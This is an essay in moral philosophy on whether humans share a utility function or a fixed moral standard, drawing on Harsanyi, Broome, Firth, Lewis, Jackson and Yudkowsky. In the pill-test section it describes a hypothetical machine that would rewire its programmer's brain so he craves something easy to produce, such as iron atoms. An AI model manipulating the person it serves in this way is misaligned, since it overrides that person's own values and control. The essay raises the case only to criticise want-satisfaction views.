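The algebra gives the same result. Write *u*(0), *u*(1) and *u*(5) for the utilities of nothing, one million and five million. Someone who maximises expected utility and prefers A to B must have

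*u*(1) > 0.89*u*(1) + 0.10*u*(5) + 0.01*u*(0).

Subtracting 0.89*u*(1) from both sides gives

0.11*u*(1) > 0.10*u*(5) + 0.01*u*(0).

If the same person prefers D to C, then

0.10*u*(5) + 0.90*u*(0) > 0.11*u*(1) + 0.89*u*(0).

Subtracting 0.89*u*(0) from both sides gives

0.10*u*(5) + 0.01*u*(0) > 0.11*u*(1),

which contradicts the earlier result. No values for the three prizes can make both choices come out right, whether the person is cautious or reckless.

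The American statistician Leonard Savage himself gave the common pair of answers when Allais posed a version of the problem to him. He later laid out the tickets in a table, decided he had made a mistake and changed one of his answers. Allais disagreed that it was a mistake, because he thought a reasonable person could care about certainty for its own sake.

We can defend the common answers without giving up the axioms. Someone who ends up with nothing after choosing B has given up a sure million, so she may feel much worse than someone who ends up with nothing after choosing D. If we count these as two different outcomes, they can have different utilities, and the contradiction disappears. But if we can always split outcomes this way, some utility function will fit any set of choices, and we learn nothing about people from hearing that they have one.

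So many people probably don't have a utility function in the strict sense. Yudkowsky admits in *The Meaning of Right* that he isn't a consistent expected-utility maximiser either. People could still share a standard in the form of a complete and transitive ranking of outcomes, even if their choices under risk are inconsistent. Such a ranking would put the child's survival above her death, but it would not determine how great a risk the passer-by should take to save her.

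### The same form and opposite rankings

Suppose that Rosa and Tom are hungry, and that each has a utility function that gives a weight of 1 to a meal for themselves and 0.5 to a meal for the other. For simplicity, suppose that half a meal counts half as much. Their functions have the same form, and a psychologist might say that they have the same values. But if there is only one meal, they disagree about who should eat it.

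| Outcome | Utility for Rosa | Utility for Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Rosa eats the meal | 1 | 0.5 |
| Tom eats the meal | 0.5 | 1 |
| Each eats half | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Nobody eats | 0 | 0 |

Rosa and Tom disagree because the word "me" in their common formula refers to different people, not because either is confused about the facts or selfish enough to want the other to starve. Two people have a common standard for judging what should happen only if they rank outcomes the same way. A shared human utility function therefore has to be more than a trait that each person has separately, like a blood group, if that trait includes a special concern for oneself or for one's own children or country.

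Rosa and Tom agree on some choices. If the choice is between one meal for Rosa and three for Tom, Rosa values the first option at 1 and the second at 1.5, while Tom values them at 0.5 and 3, so both want Tom to have the three meals. They agree whenever one of them stands to gain more than twice as much as the other would.

A stranger could give the life of the child on the railway track only a thousandth of the weight he gives his own and still interrupt a walk to save her, because the walk matters far less to him than a thousandth of his life. So we would expect almost everyone to approve of the rescue even if each person cares mainly about himself and only slightly about others. To find out whether people share a ranking, we have to look at cases where helping requires a large sacrifice, such as when two people want the last seat in a lifeboat.

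### Preferences about being someone else

Rosa and Tom disagree about who should eat, but they would presumably agree that it is better to be the one who eats. Perhaps everyone ranks lives the same way, even if people rank outcomes differently. The economist John Harsanyi thought so, and his argument is the most direct attempt to show that all humans have the same preferences behind their different tastes.

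Preferences of this kind are called extended preferences. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, illustrate them with two diners. Makena prefers meat and Laurence prefers fish. Each may also have a preference between eating meat as Makena, with her tastes, and eating fish as Laurence, with his. Economists became interested in extended preferences because many of them think a person's life goes well to the extent that her preferences are satisfied. Makena's ordinary preferences rank her own options and Laurence's rank his, so we can't tell from either ranking which of them is better off, but we could from a ranking that includes both lives.

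Greaves and Lederman argue that Makena can have a preference about being Laurence even if she couldn't possibly be identical to him. They use an example from the American philosopher John Perry, who noticed in a supermarket that someone was spilling sugar and only later realised that he was the one doing it. He learned which of the people in the world he was. Similarly, a preference can be about which person one is as well as what the world is like. Makena can have such a preference while knowing she is not Laurence, just as a patient who knows she will stay ill can still prefer to be cured.

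So extended preferences make sense, but it is another question whether everyone has the same ones. Harsanyi's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If two people have different preferences, something in their genes or history causes the difference.
2. We can include all such causes in the description of a life.
3. Anyone subject to the same causes would have the same preferences.
4. So everyone has the same preferences between lives that we have fully described.

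The first three steps may well be true, but they don't support the conclusion. Broome (1993) shows why in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*. A person's age, for example, may affect how much she likes comfort and excitement, but that doesn't tell us whether she would like to be older.

Broome's formula for this person is

*U* = (*t*/100) log *c* + (1 − *t*/100) log *e*,

where *t* is her age, *c* is the amount of comfort in her life and *e* is the amount of excitement. As she gets older, comfort counts for more. Suppose that *c* is 100 and *e* is 10, so that their logarithms to base 10 are 2 and 1. Then *U* is 1.25 when she is 25 and 1.5 when she is 50. It looks as though she is better off at 50.

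But we can multiply her utility function at each age by any positive number without changing what it tells us about her preferences at that age. If we multiply *U* by 100/*t*, we get another function,

*V* = log *c* + (100/*t* − 1) log *e*,

which ranks combinations of comfort and excitement in exactly the same way at every age. *V* is 5 when she is 25 and 3 when she is 50, so now it looks as though she was better off at 25. Neither result means anything. Age determines which preferences she has, and the formula contains no information about how she ranks different ages.

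Harsanyi makes the same mistake with whole lives. A single formula might predict everyone's preferences from their genes and upbringing, and the laws of psychology would then be the same for all of us. But the formula would assign different rankings to people with different histories, so there would still be no ranking that everybody shares.

Broome, for example, would rather be an academic, with an academic's values and salary, than a financial adviser with a financial adviser's values and salary. He knows he would care less about knowledge if he were a financial adviser, but he cares about it now and compares the two lives by his present values. He expects a financial adviser would make the opposite choice. The French economist Serge-Christophe Kolm hoped to remove such differences by including their causes in the descriptions of the lives, but thinking about what causes a preference doesn't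 free anyone from that cause's influence.

Broome also considers a different argument, which he finds in Harsanyi and the American economist Kenneth Arrow. If I took on every aspect of another person's character, nothing would be left of my own. That life would therefore be exactly as good for me, or for anyone else who imagines living it, as it is for the person who lives it. If people prefer whatever would be better for them, everyone must rank the two lives the same way. Broome accepts everything except the claim that people prefer what would be better for them. A banker's life doesn't go better just because some academic would prefer it. The claim might hold if limited to rational and well-informed people, but Broome doubts that he or the financial adviser is irrational or ill-informed. He thinks that lives contain different kinds of good and that there may be no fact about which of the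 two lives is better.

Greaves and Lederman agree that Harsanyi's argument fails. They borrow an example from Broome's *Extended preferences* (1998), in which Olga values understanding more than money and Neil values money more than understanding. Olga prefers an academic's life and Neil a banker's, even if we describe each life along with everything that would cause someone to enjoy it. More information wouldn't obviously change their preferences, unless we define rationality to include a theory of which life is better.

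They also argue that extended preferences are a poor basis for judging well-being even if we find some way to combine different people's rankings. In a version of their argument, Olga has a badly paid lectureship and Neil has a junior job at a bank. If they changed professions, Olga would get a senior job at the bank and Neil would get a professorship. Neither wants to change, because Olga prefers any academic post to any job in banking and Neil prefers the reverse. On the view that people are better off when they get what they prefer, each is better off staying in their current profession.

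But suppose Olga and Neil both think it is better to be the professor than the lecturer, and better to be the senior banker than the junior one. If their agreement settles who is better off, the ranking is circular. Olga the lecturer is better off than Olga the senior banker, who is better off than Neil the junior banker, who is better off than Neil the professor, who is better off than Olga the lecturer.

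We could avoid the circle by insisting that a rational Olga would defer to Neil about what is good for Neil. Greaves and Lederman think this also has serious drawbacks. They conclude that a theory based on extended preferences must either override some people's preferences about their own lives, leave very many lives impossible to compare, or accept an odd and ungrounded connection between what people prefer and what is better for them.

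Even if Harsanyi had been right, he would not have shown that people rank outcomes the same way. Rosa and Tom could agree about which lives are better to live and still each want the meal for themselves. To get from extended preferences to ethics, Harsanyi added the idea that moral judgments are the preferences of someone with an equal chance of being anybody. Rosa and Tom don't have the impartiality this requires.

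### What people around the world value

We can't prove by argument alone that people rank outcomes the same way, so we have to look at what they value. This is difficult because people who disagree may have the same ultimate values but different beliefs, as in the earlier case of people who kill their elderly parents. Agreement can also mislead us, since people with different goals may value the same thing as a means to those goals.

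The best-known evidence of agreement is *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), in which the anthropologists Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse searched ethnographic records of 60 societies for moral judgments about seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting other people's property. Of the 962 judgments they found, 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, islands in Micronesia where people could admire someone for stealing openly to show dominance.

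This is strong evidence that people almost everywhere approve of certain kinds of behaviour, but much weaker evidence that they share a utility function, which has to specify how much each value counts. Two societies can both praise loyalty to relatives and fairness, yet one may expect an official to give his cousin a job while the other would imprison the official for doing so. People can also approve of helping "the group" and disagree about who belongs to it. And cooperation is useful for almost any shared goal, including raiding neighbours, so agreement about its value may be mostly agreement about means.

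The Moral Machine experiment asked people to make trade-offs directly. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2018) built a website that showed visitors a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. Visitors chose whether the car should stay on course or swerve, which determined who would die. The victims varied in number and in traits such as age, sex, fitness and social status. The researchers collected nearly 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences overall were for saving humans rather than animals, more lives rather than fewer, and the young rather than the old.

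The strength of these preferences differed between countries. People in a cluster of mostly Asian and Middle Eastern countries were less inclined to favour the young, and people in a cluster that included much of Latin America were much less inclined to favour humans over pets. Since the website told everyone who would die, different beliefs about the consequences probably don't explain most of the variation. The responses are therefore better evidence about ultimate values than a survey on the treatment of elderly parents would be. But the participants chose to visit the website, and many were young, educated men. They were also playing something like a game, and may not have thought hard about their answers. The results suggest that people share some important preferences but weight them differently.

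In *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), the psychologists Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev compared seven waves of the World Values Survey, which cover 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. They found that countries' values had moved further apart on average, especially on tolerance and self-expression, and that the gap had grown most between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. Countries near one another, however, had become more alike.

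Many of the survey's questions don't separate ends from means. A father may want his children to be obedient because he thinks obedience is good in itself, or because he lives in a dangerous place where disobedient children get hurt. If he moved somewhere safer, only the second reason would disappear. The widening gap could therefore come partly from differences in circumstances. But the gap is still evidence against the simple idea that people will come to agree as they grow richer and better informed, since most of the world became both over those forty years.

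### Would people agree after reflection?

Someone who believes in a shared standard can accept all this evidence and still argue that humans might share one after idealisation, if they knew all the facts and had thought everything through. The evidence comes from real people, who are ignorant and inconsistent and rarely think for long about what they value. Some philosophers define "good" in terms of what an ideally informed adviser would want. Even if that definition is wrong, we can ask whether different people's advisers would agree.

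In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the Australian philosopher Michael Smith argues that our idea of a reason for action assumes that all fully rational people would want the same things. Such people have no false beliefs, know every relevant fact and have made their desires as coherent as possible. On his view, saying that there is a reason to save the child means that they would all want the passer-by to save her. Smith accepts that if fully rational people wouldn't agree, there are no reasons of this kind. He is hopeful that they would, partly because moral argument tends to lead people to agree. For example, people used to be deeply divided about slavery, and now hardly anybody defends it.

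The history of slavery gives Smith some support, but it isn't clear how much of the change came from reasoning. Wars, laws and economic changes also helped to end slavery, and many people condemned it because their parents did. Ignorance wasn't the only obstacle either. In ancient Rome, freed slaves often bought slaves of their own, although they knew from experience what slavery was like. They could have seen that it was evil without any new facts if they had cared about the people they bought as much as they cared about themselves. Smith has to show that full rationality would have made them care.

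*The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives a biological reason to expect agreement. It draws on the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who argue that all humans must have the same complex mental machinery. A complex organ depends on many genes working together. If a mental organ needs ten genes, and each is independently inherited and present in half the population, only about one person in a thousand will have all ten. The organ would then work too rarely for natural selection to favour it. Complex organs can therefore evolve only if nearly everyone has the genes for them, so the differences between people have to be fairly shallow.

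This is a good argument that people have the same basic emotions and ways of reasoning. But people who learn language with the same mental machinery grow up speaking Finnish or Tamil, depending on where they live. Rosa and Tom could have identical brains and still disagree about the meal. Small differences might matter as well. Two people who both feel sympathy and loyalty may make opposite choices if one feels sympathy slightly more strongly.

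Yudkowsky doesn't assume that people would agree on everything. In *The Meaning of Right*, he says that "right" refers to a huge computation that includes the arguments that would persuade him if he heard them, and that his present values approximate where those arguments would lead. He adds that this works only to the extent that the result is coherent. His earlier *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposes that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", where those wishes converge. A strong, clear preference held by a tenth of humanity could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. Having a rule for dealing with disagreement is no evidence that the disagreement would go away.

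### Which idealisation?

Idealisation is fairly easy when better information would only correct a factual mistake. A woman who gives money to a charity because she wants to feed orphans would stop giving if she found out that its director was stealing the money, but she would still want to feed orphans. Idealisation is harder when people have conflicting goals, or no settled goals, because it then involves choosing which goals to use.

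The American philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that different idealisations would then give different results. He imagines a novel that contains no false statements but tends to turn its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would turn her into one. Her true values are egoistic if her idealised self has read everything, but altruistic if her idealised self avoids corrupting influences. She would call the book brainwashing before reading it and say afterwards that it had opened her eyes. The order in which she reads things might matter too, since a book that would have convinced her early on may look silly to her later.

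Savage and Allais are a real example. Both fully understood the choices and had thought about them for a long time. Savage concluded that his preferences should change to fit the axiom, while Allais concluded that the axiom was wrong because it didn't fit reasonable preferences. An idealisation that prioritises general principles would lead to Savage's conclusion, while one that prioritises firm judgments about particular cases might lead to Allais's. If their disagreement is about what to value, no further fact about the lottery tickets would settle it.

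We might let each person choose how to idealise their own values. But people can be as conflicted about this as about anything else, and they can choose badly. A member of a cult may want to be idealised by listening only to the leader. If we object that he wouldn't want this if he were better informed, we are using one idealisation to choose another, and we need to explain why we started with that one. It would be circular to say that he should use the procedure his idealised self would choose, because that self depends on the procedure, and a procedure that turned him into a fanatic would probably also make him approve of it.

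Idealisation also doesn't make Rosa and Tom agree if it only adds information and consistency. They already know everything relevant about the meal, and their preferences are coherent. They would agree if idealisation made each of them give equal weight to both people's meals, since both would then be indifferent about which of them eats. But this would add impartiality to the procedure, and impartiality is one of the values that people disagree about. Smith could reply that a person who favours himself only because he is himself isn't fully rational, but Smith would then need an argument for this that doesn't already assume that everyone matters equally.

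None of this proves that people would disagree. Every sensible way of idealising people might lead to nearly the same values. Some vagueness would also be harmless, just as there are bald people even though nobody can say exactly how much hair a bald person may have. But nobody has idealised even one person in this way, so confidence that all of humanity would converge goes well beyond the evidence.

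A more modest hope is that people's idealised rankings would overlap. We could then call one outcome better than another by the shared standard if nearly everyone would prefer it on nearly any sensible idealisation. We can't require unanimity, because a single person who enjoyed the child's death would then stop us from ranking her survival above it. A "nearly everyone" rule can rank outcomes in a circle even when each person's ranking is consistent. But each person has to reject at least one step in any circle, so if 99 per cent of people must support every step, a circle needs at least a hundred outcomes.

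A standard of this kind would violate the completeness axiom, so no single utility function could represent it. A set of functions could, if one outcome counts as better than another when nearly all of the functions assign it a higher number. The child's survival would almost certainly rank above an uninterrupted walk. Three meals for Tom would rank above one for Rosa if most people were at least as generous as she is. If there is only one meal and idealisation leaves Rosa and Tom as partial as they are now, the standard wouldn't rank either person's eating it above the other's. They could toss a coin, which would give each an expected utility of 0.75, but this would be a bargain, because each would still prefer to have the meal.

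## Subjectivism with a fixed standard

Even if people's values overlap a great deal, anyone who defends a shared standard still has to explain how those values could make moral claims true. Almost everyone enjoys gossip, but that doesn't make gossip right. Subjectivists answer that moral claims are about people's attitudes. On the simplest version of this view, a woman who says it is right to rescue the child on the track means only that she approves of rescuing the child.

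Simple subjectivism has two well-known problems. It makes people almost infallible, because they usually know what they approve of. A slave trader who approved of his trade would have been telling the truth when he called it right. If he later gave it up in horror, he couldn't say he had been mistaken, because he reported his attitude accurately both times.

It also implies that people who seem to disagree about ethics don't contradict each other. Suppose Nadia says that eating meat is wrong and her brother Paul says that it isn't. If she means that she disapproves and he means that he doesn't, they are both right, just as two people can be when one says "I'm cold" and the other says "I'm not". The American philosopher Charles Stevenson replied that their attitudes still clash, because each wants the other to eat differently. That explains why they argue, but not why each thinks the other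 has said something false.

Defining "right" as "my society approves" doesn't help much. Nadia and Paul could then contradict each other, but anyone who condemned slavery in a society that approved of it would have been wrong by definition.

### Better-informed approval

Idealisation solves the problem of infallibility. A man may approve of a dam because he doesn't know it will flood a village upstream. If "right" means what he would approve of with full information, his current approval can be mistaken.

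The American philosopher Roderick Firth proposed in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952) that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. Such an observer knows all the non-moral facts, can vividly imagine what everyone involved goes through, is impartial, dispassionate and consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. Firth left out moral facts because it would be circular to define rightness by the approval of someone who already knew what was right. On his account, Nadia and Paul really contradict each other, because they make opposite claims about how the same kind of observer would react. But the philosopher Richard Brandt objected that two ideal observers might react differently, in which case Firth's definition wouldn't make either reaction correct.

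David Lewis required less of his ideal judges in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989). He distinguished valuing something from merely wanting it, and held that to value something is to want to want it. A smoker who is trying to quit wants a cigarette but wishes she didn't, so she doesn't value smoking. Something is a value, according to Lewis, if we would be disposed to value it once we had imagined it as fully as possible. People can be wrong about what is a value, since they often haven't fully imagined the things they value. Lewis didn't require impartiality, and he didn't claim to know that everyone would be disposed to value the same things.

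### The pill test

Idealisation corrects people's ignorance, but attitudes can also change without any change in what people know. In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky imagines being slipped a pill that makes him want to kill people. He thinks it would still be wrong for him to kill them, and most people would agree. A simple subjectivist has to say that killing becomes right once the pill makes Yudkowsky approve of it.

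The pill would also make it easy for people to do the right thing. Suppose the passer-by on the railway path has a pill that would make him approve of leaving the child there. If all that matters is that he acts as he approves, he would do the right thing either by pulling her clear or by swallowing the pill and walking on.

*Morality as Fixed Computation* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes a machine whose programmer has told it to do what he wants. The machine scores each possible future by how much he would then want the things in it. Twenty units of something he weakly wants score 20, and thirty units of something he strongly wants score 60. If what he wants now is hard to get, the machine's best plan is to change his brain so that he strongly wants something easy to produce, such as iron atoms. Yudkowsky points out that people don't judge the future this way, because if they did, they would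 be delighted to crave something easy to get.

A commenter on the essay objects that ascetics do train themselves to want less. But ascetics usually do this because they already think a simple life is better, so they are judging the change by values they had beforehand, whereas the programmer had no such reason to crave iron.

Full information might not make any difference to someone who has taken the pill. He could know everything about his victims, imagine their pain vividly and enjoy it. Firth could reply that such a person isn't normal, but if everyone took the pill, he would be. A subjectivist might say that mind-altering drugs don't count as ideal conditions, but people could have had strange values without drugs. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin suggested that if humans grew up in the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their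 brothers. If what is right depends on what these women would approve of after reflection, and they would still approve of the killing, then it would be right for them to kill their brothers.

### Two places and one place

A subjectivist can avoid this result by changing what the word "right" refers to. Yudkowsky's *2-Place and 1-Place Words* (2008) explains the idea with functions. In its example, an artist named Fred draws pulp magazine covers on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. Fred assumes that the monster will find her attractive because she *is* attractive. Attractiveness is a two-place function, because it depends on both the admirer and the person admired, but Fred treats it as a one-place function that depends only on the woman.

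However, we can turn a two-place function into a one-place function by fixing one of its inputs. Addition takes two numbers, but if we fix the first as 2, we get a function that adds 2 to any number. Similarly, if we fix the admirer as Fred, we get a function that takes only the person admired. Yudkowsky calls this function Sexiness_20934 and supposes it gives the woman a score of 5. The monster uses a different function, which gives her 0.01 and gives a slime mould 3. Fred and the monster could agree on all these scores. Fred's function is a set of rules about things like curves and skin texture, and Fred isn't part of those rules.

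We can do the same with morality. Let *R*(*p*, *a*) be the score that person *p*'s standard gives to act *a*, and suppose that the pill changes the passer-by's standard like this:

| Act | His standard before the pill | His standard after the pill |
|---|---|---|
| Pulling the child clear | 100 | −20 |
| Leaving her on the track | −100 | 50 |

If "right" is a two-place word, we judge his act by whichever standard he has at the time, so after the pill he ought to leave her. If it is a one-place word that refers to the standard in the first column, then leaving her has a score of −100 whether or not he has taken the pill. The pill changes which standard he acts on, but it can't change the scores the old standard gives, just as switching a calculator from addition to multiplication doesn't change the sum of 2 and 3.

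The reference to calculators is close to one of Yudkowsky's own comparisons. He imagines one calculator designed to work out 2 + 3, and another designed to work out what it will itself display when someone presses those keys. The first can make a mistake, but the second can't, because whatever it displays is the correct answer. Yudkowsky thinks people who wonder what they ought to do are like the first calculator, because they aren't trying to predict their own decision.

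### Rightness as a computation

The huge computation that Yudkowsky identifies with rightness is a one-place function of this kind. He introduces it in *The Meaning of Right* with a simple machine whose only goal is to keep a child alive. The machine starts from situations in which the child lives and works backwards, marking whatever leads to them. If jumping in the air would save her, it marks jumping, though the mark isn't a physical part of the jump. Whether the mark is correct depends on an empirical fact about what jumping would cause and a logical fact about what the marking procedure produces given those effects.

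He makes the same point with remainders. Imagine a woman who has never learned arithmetic, but whose brain automatically registers the remainder when a group of objects is divided by five. Groups of 17 and 2 would look alike to her in this respect. If she thought the remainder was a physical property of the objects, like electric charge, she would be wrong. But she would be right that 17 objects have a remainder of 2 and not 3. She could even discover laws, such as that any group whose number ends in 7 has a remainder of 2.

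Yudkowsky thinks people perceive rightness in roughly the way she perceives remainders. The human function is far more complicated because it depends on whether anyone dies, whether people are happy and in control of their own lives, whether justice is done, and much else. No single consideration always decides what is right, so Yudkowsky wouldn't drag the child off the tracks if doing so would make everyone on Earth unable to love. Nobody can write down the whole function, because it is too long and people can't inspect their own brains well enough to find it.

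Because the function also includes arguments that would change a person's mind, Yudkowsky doesn't think people should automatically trust their intuitions. He considers a man who says that interracial marriage disgusts him and calls this his moral intuition. Yudkowsky replies that no general rule requires people to obey their intuitions, and that such a marriage doesn't hurt anyone if both partners consent. The man can use his own standard to accept this argument and decide that his disgust was a mistake.

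Yudkowsky calls moral judgments both "subjunctively objective" and "subjectively objective". They are subjunctively objective, like mathematics, because they would still be true if people's minds were different, as the pill test illustrates. They are subjectively objective, like probability, because a person experiences them as something he can't change. For example, the probability a gambler should assign to the next card being an ace depends on what he knows, but he can't raise it by hoping. Similarly, Yudkowsky finds that he wants to save lives, and he says he wouldn't stop wanting to even if he could do so at will.

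The two phrases describe different things. Whether killing would be wrong after the pill depends on what "wrong" refers to, while whether a person can change his values, or would choose to, depends on his psychology. A fanatic can be just as unable and unwilling to change his values, so the second kind of objectivity is no evidence of whether they are correct.

### Dividing a pie

*By Which It May Be Judged* applies the theory to fairness. Three people find a pie at the same moment in a place that nobody owns. Zaire wants all of it. Yancy thinks a third each is fair. Xannon thinks it would be fair to give everyone's idea of fairness equal weight. Yudkowsky agrees with Yancy. He thinks fairness in this simple case is a mathematical procedure that divides the pie into equal parts, and anyone who applies it to three people arrives at a third each.

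He rejects Xannon's proposal as circular. If "fair" only meant "what everyone thinks is fair", people would have nothing to think about when they wondered what was fair. The circularity is less of a problem than he suggests if only one person holds this view. Suppose Zaire sincerely thinks it is fair for him to have everything, Yancy favors an equal split, and Xannon averages all three people's ideas, including his own. Xannon's division must equal the average of itself and the other two, so it is halfway between Zaire's and Yancy's. Zaire gets two-thirds of the pie, and Yancy and Xannon get a sixth each. But if all three people adopt Xannon's view, any division equals the average of three copies of itself, so the rule excludes nothing. Xannon's method works only if somebody else has an independent idea of fairness, and it gives Zaire a larger share for holding an extreme one.

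In more complicated cases, Yudkowsky says, two people who argue about fairness may be using the same function, but one of them has miscalculated. They may have different beliefs about the world, such as how many pies there are. Or they may be using the word "fair" for different functions, in which case they want different things rather than disagree about any one thing.

It can be hard to tell a miscalculation from a different utility function. Yudkowsky imagines that the pie contains only enough food to keep one person alive. Someone who insists on dividing it equally instead of drawing lots has made a mistake if he cares about giving everyone an equal chance. But if he thinks fairness means equal shares even when everyone starves, he may have calculated correctly. Yudkowsky stipulates that the conclusion doesn't follow from the man's own axioms. In a real argument, people would have to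 work out what his axioms were, and he might not know them himself.

### Moore's open question

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the British philosopher G. E. Moore argued against any theory that identifies goodness with something else. If "good" meant "pleasant", asking whether everything pleasant is good would be like asking whether everything pleasant is pleasant. But the first question is a sensible one, so Moore concluded that the two words don't mean the same thing, and he thought the argument would work against any other definition too. In Yudkowsky's case, the question is whether an act that scores well on the huge function is really right.

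Yudkowsky answers that "right" and "that big function" refer to the same computation. Someone who could replace both terms with a complete description would see that asking whether the function is right is asking whether *A* = *A*. Asking why happiness is good is nearly the same, because happiness is one of the items in the function. He compares this question to asking why 4 = 4, although the people who ask it expect it to be like asking why 2 + 2 = 4.

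*By Which It May Be Judged* argues that the question feels open because people can't inspect the workings of their own minds. When something feels right to them, they are thinking about life, friendship, freedom and so on, not about a logical function. Even a perfectly accurate written description of that function would look nothing like the feeling.

This is a good reply to Moore's argument as it stands. Someone can understand both 8,633 and 89 × 97 and still wonder whether they are equal, although they are. An identity can therefore be true even if we can sensibly wonder about it, and the huge function would be much harder to recognise than a product of two numbers.

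But if Yudkowsky had taken the pill long ago, he could have given the same answer. "Right" and "the function that my brain uses" would again have referred to the same thing, and *A* would still have equalled *A*. So he has shown that Moore's question doesn't refute his theory, but not that the function he actually uses deserves the name "right" more than another would.

### Jackson's moral functionalism

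The Australian philosopher Frank Jackson developed a similar theory in *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998), but he started from public moral opinion instead of individual brains. He uses the term "folk morality" for the network of moral beliefs that people share. Some of these beliefs connect moral words to ordinary descriptions, such as the belief that it is wrong to hurt people for fun. Others connect moral words to one another, such as the belief that if I have a right to something, you have a duty not to take it from me. Still others connect moral judgments to action, such as the belief that people who think they ought to do something usually have some motivation to do it.

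Jackson defines all the moral words at once, using a method he took from Lewis. A detective may know that one person bought the poison, gave it to a second person and was later blackmailed by a third. She can define the three suspects by what they did to each other before she knows who any of them are. Similarly, we can write out folk morality, replace "right", "good", "duty" and the other moral words with variables, and say that an act *A* is right if and only if

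there are properties *x*, *y*, *z*, … such that *M*(*x*, *y*, *z*, …), and *A* has *x*.

Here *M* is the theory with its moral words removed, and *x* is the variable that replaced "right". Because present opinions are often confused, Jackson uses what he calls mature folk morality, the theory people would reach after enough reflection and debate.

Jackson also argues that rightness must be a property we could describe without moral words. If two situations are alike in every descriptive detail, they can't differ morally. In principle, we could therefore describe every possible situation in which an act is right in non-moral terms. The full description would be absurdly long, but it would apply to all and only the right acts in every possible case. He holds that if two properties necessarily go together like this, they are the same property. Many philosophers disagree. A triangle with equal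 sides must have equal angles, and vice versa, yet these seem to be different properties.

Jackson and Yudkowsky think that moral claims can be true in a universe without irreducible values, that the full standard is too complicated for anyone to state, and that present opinions approximate it. Jackson's theory makes better sense of Nadia and Paul, because they learned the word "wrong" from the same community and so can be talking about the same property even if they would never agree about meat. But his theory requires mature folk morality to converge, and he accepts that if different communities would end up with different theories, their moral words may refer to different properties.

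Jackson's theory faces the pill test as well. If the relevant theory is whatever the people in a situation would come to accept, the pill could change what is right by changing their theory. To avoid this, "right" must refer to the property picked out by the theory that *we* would come to accept, and we must use that property to judge everyone else. So Jackson's theory needs a fixed standard, as Yudkowsky's does.

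### Does fixing the standard make it objective?

Units of length work in a similar way. A metal bar near Paris once defined the metre. The philosopher Saul Kripke pointed out that if someone had heated the bar, it would have been longer than a metre. We use the length that the bar actually had, so nobody's height depends on what might have happened to the bar. But nobody thinks the metre is more correct than the foot, and choosing a different bar would have given us a different unit without being a mistake.

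If moral standards are like this, people who have taken the pill would make no mistake when they say that killing is right. We would also be correct to say that killing is wrong in their world, because each group's moral words refer to its own standard. Yudkowsky's woman who sees remainders has a similar problem. It is an objective fact that 17 has a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, but neither fact determines which number she should divide by.

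Lewis considered fixing the standard to our actual dispositions, and thought this made the worry harder to express but did not remove it. He said we might have been disposed to value seasickness and petty sleaze. If we had then used the word "value" just as we do now, fixing it to the dispositions we actually had, we would have spoken truly in calling them values.

Several philosophers have described Yudkowsky's account of fairness as treating the word as a rigid designator, a term that refers to the same thing in every possible situation. He resists the label and says that he cares about fairness itself, not the word. This is a reasonable description of his own motives, but it doesn't answer Lewis's worry, because someone on the pill could also say that he cares about killing itself, not the word "right".

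A better reply is that we can't compare standards without using one. If I ask whether my standard is really better than the one the pill would give me, I have to mean something by "better". My standard probably scores higher if I judge by it and lower if I judge by the other one. A realist will say that "better" refers to something that doesn't depend on either standard, but she then has to explain what that is.

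Fixing the standard also affects what people should do, so it isn't only a change in wording. A simple subjectivist who is offered the pill can't object that it would make him do wrong, since by then he would approve of what he did. A subjectivist with a fixed standard can say that he ought to refuse the pill, because if he takes it people will die, and that would be wrong. On this view, the passer-by can't excuse himself by taking his pill either.

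So a fixed standard is attitude-independent in the sense that, once people have picked it out, its verdicts don't change when attitudes do. But actual attitudes still determine which standard "right" refers to, and moral realists usually deny that attitudes play even this role. Lewis acknowledged this difference. He thought that, strictly speaking, Mackie was right that nothing meets all the conditions for being a value, but that, loosely speaking, we can call whatever comes close enough a value.

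### One computation or one for each person

The philosopher Toby Ord tried to summarise Yudkowsky's theory: "I should do *X*" means that I would try to do *X* if I were fully informed. Yudkowsky wrote *Morality as Fixed Computation* to explain why this was wrong. He thinks that people who ask what they should do are asking how to save their friends, how everyone can have more fun, and many other things, not how they themselves would behave under ideal conditions.

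In the discussion that followed, Ord asked where this question comes from. If each person *P* has a question, *Q_P*, that determines what "should" means when *P* says it, we need to know what *Q_P* contains. He gave the example of Mary, who values only her own pleasure but would come to value everyone's if she heard certain arguments. He asked whether "should", when Mary says it, refers to her own pleasure or to everyone's.

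Yudkowsky replied that Mary's question includes both her present concern with her own pleasure and her tendency to change her mind when she hears those arguments. He distinguished this question from its extrapolated version, the one the arguments would lead her to, and said that "should" ordinarily refers to the extrapolated version. On this reading, Mary ought to promote everyone's pleasure.

That is much closer to Ord's summary than Yudkowsky's opening rejection suggests. The main difference is that, for Yudkowsky, the process has to begin with Mary as she actually is. If somebody drugged her so that she was no longer open to the arguments, Ord's wording might imply that she should now care only about herself, while on Yudkowsky's view the drug would only stop her from doing what she should.

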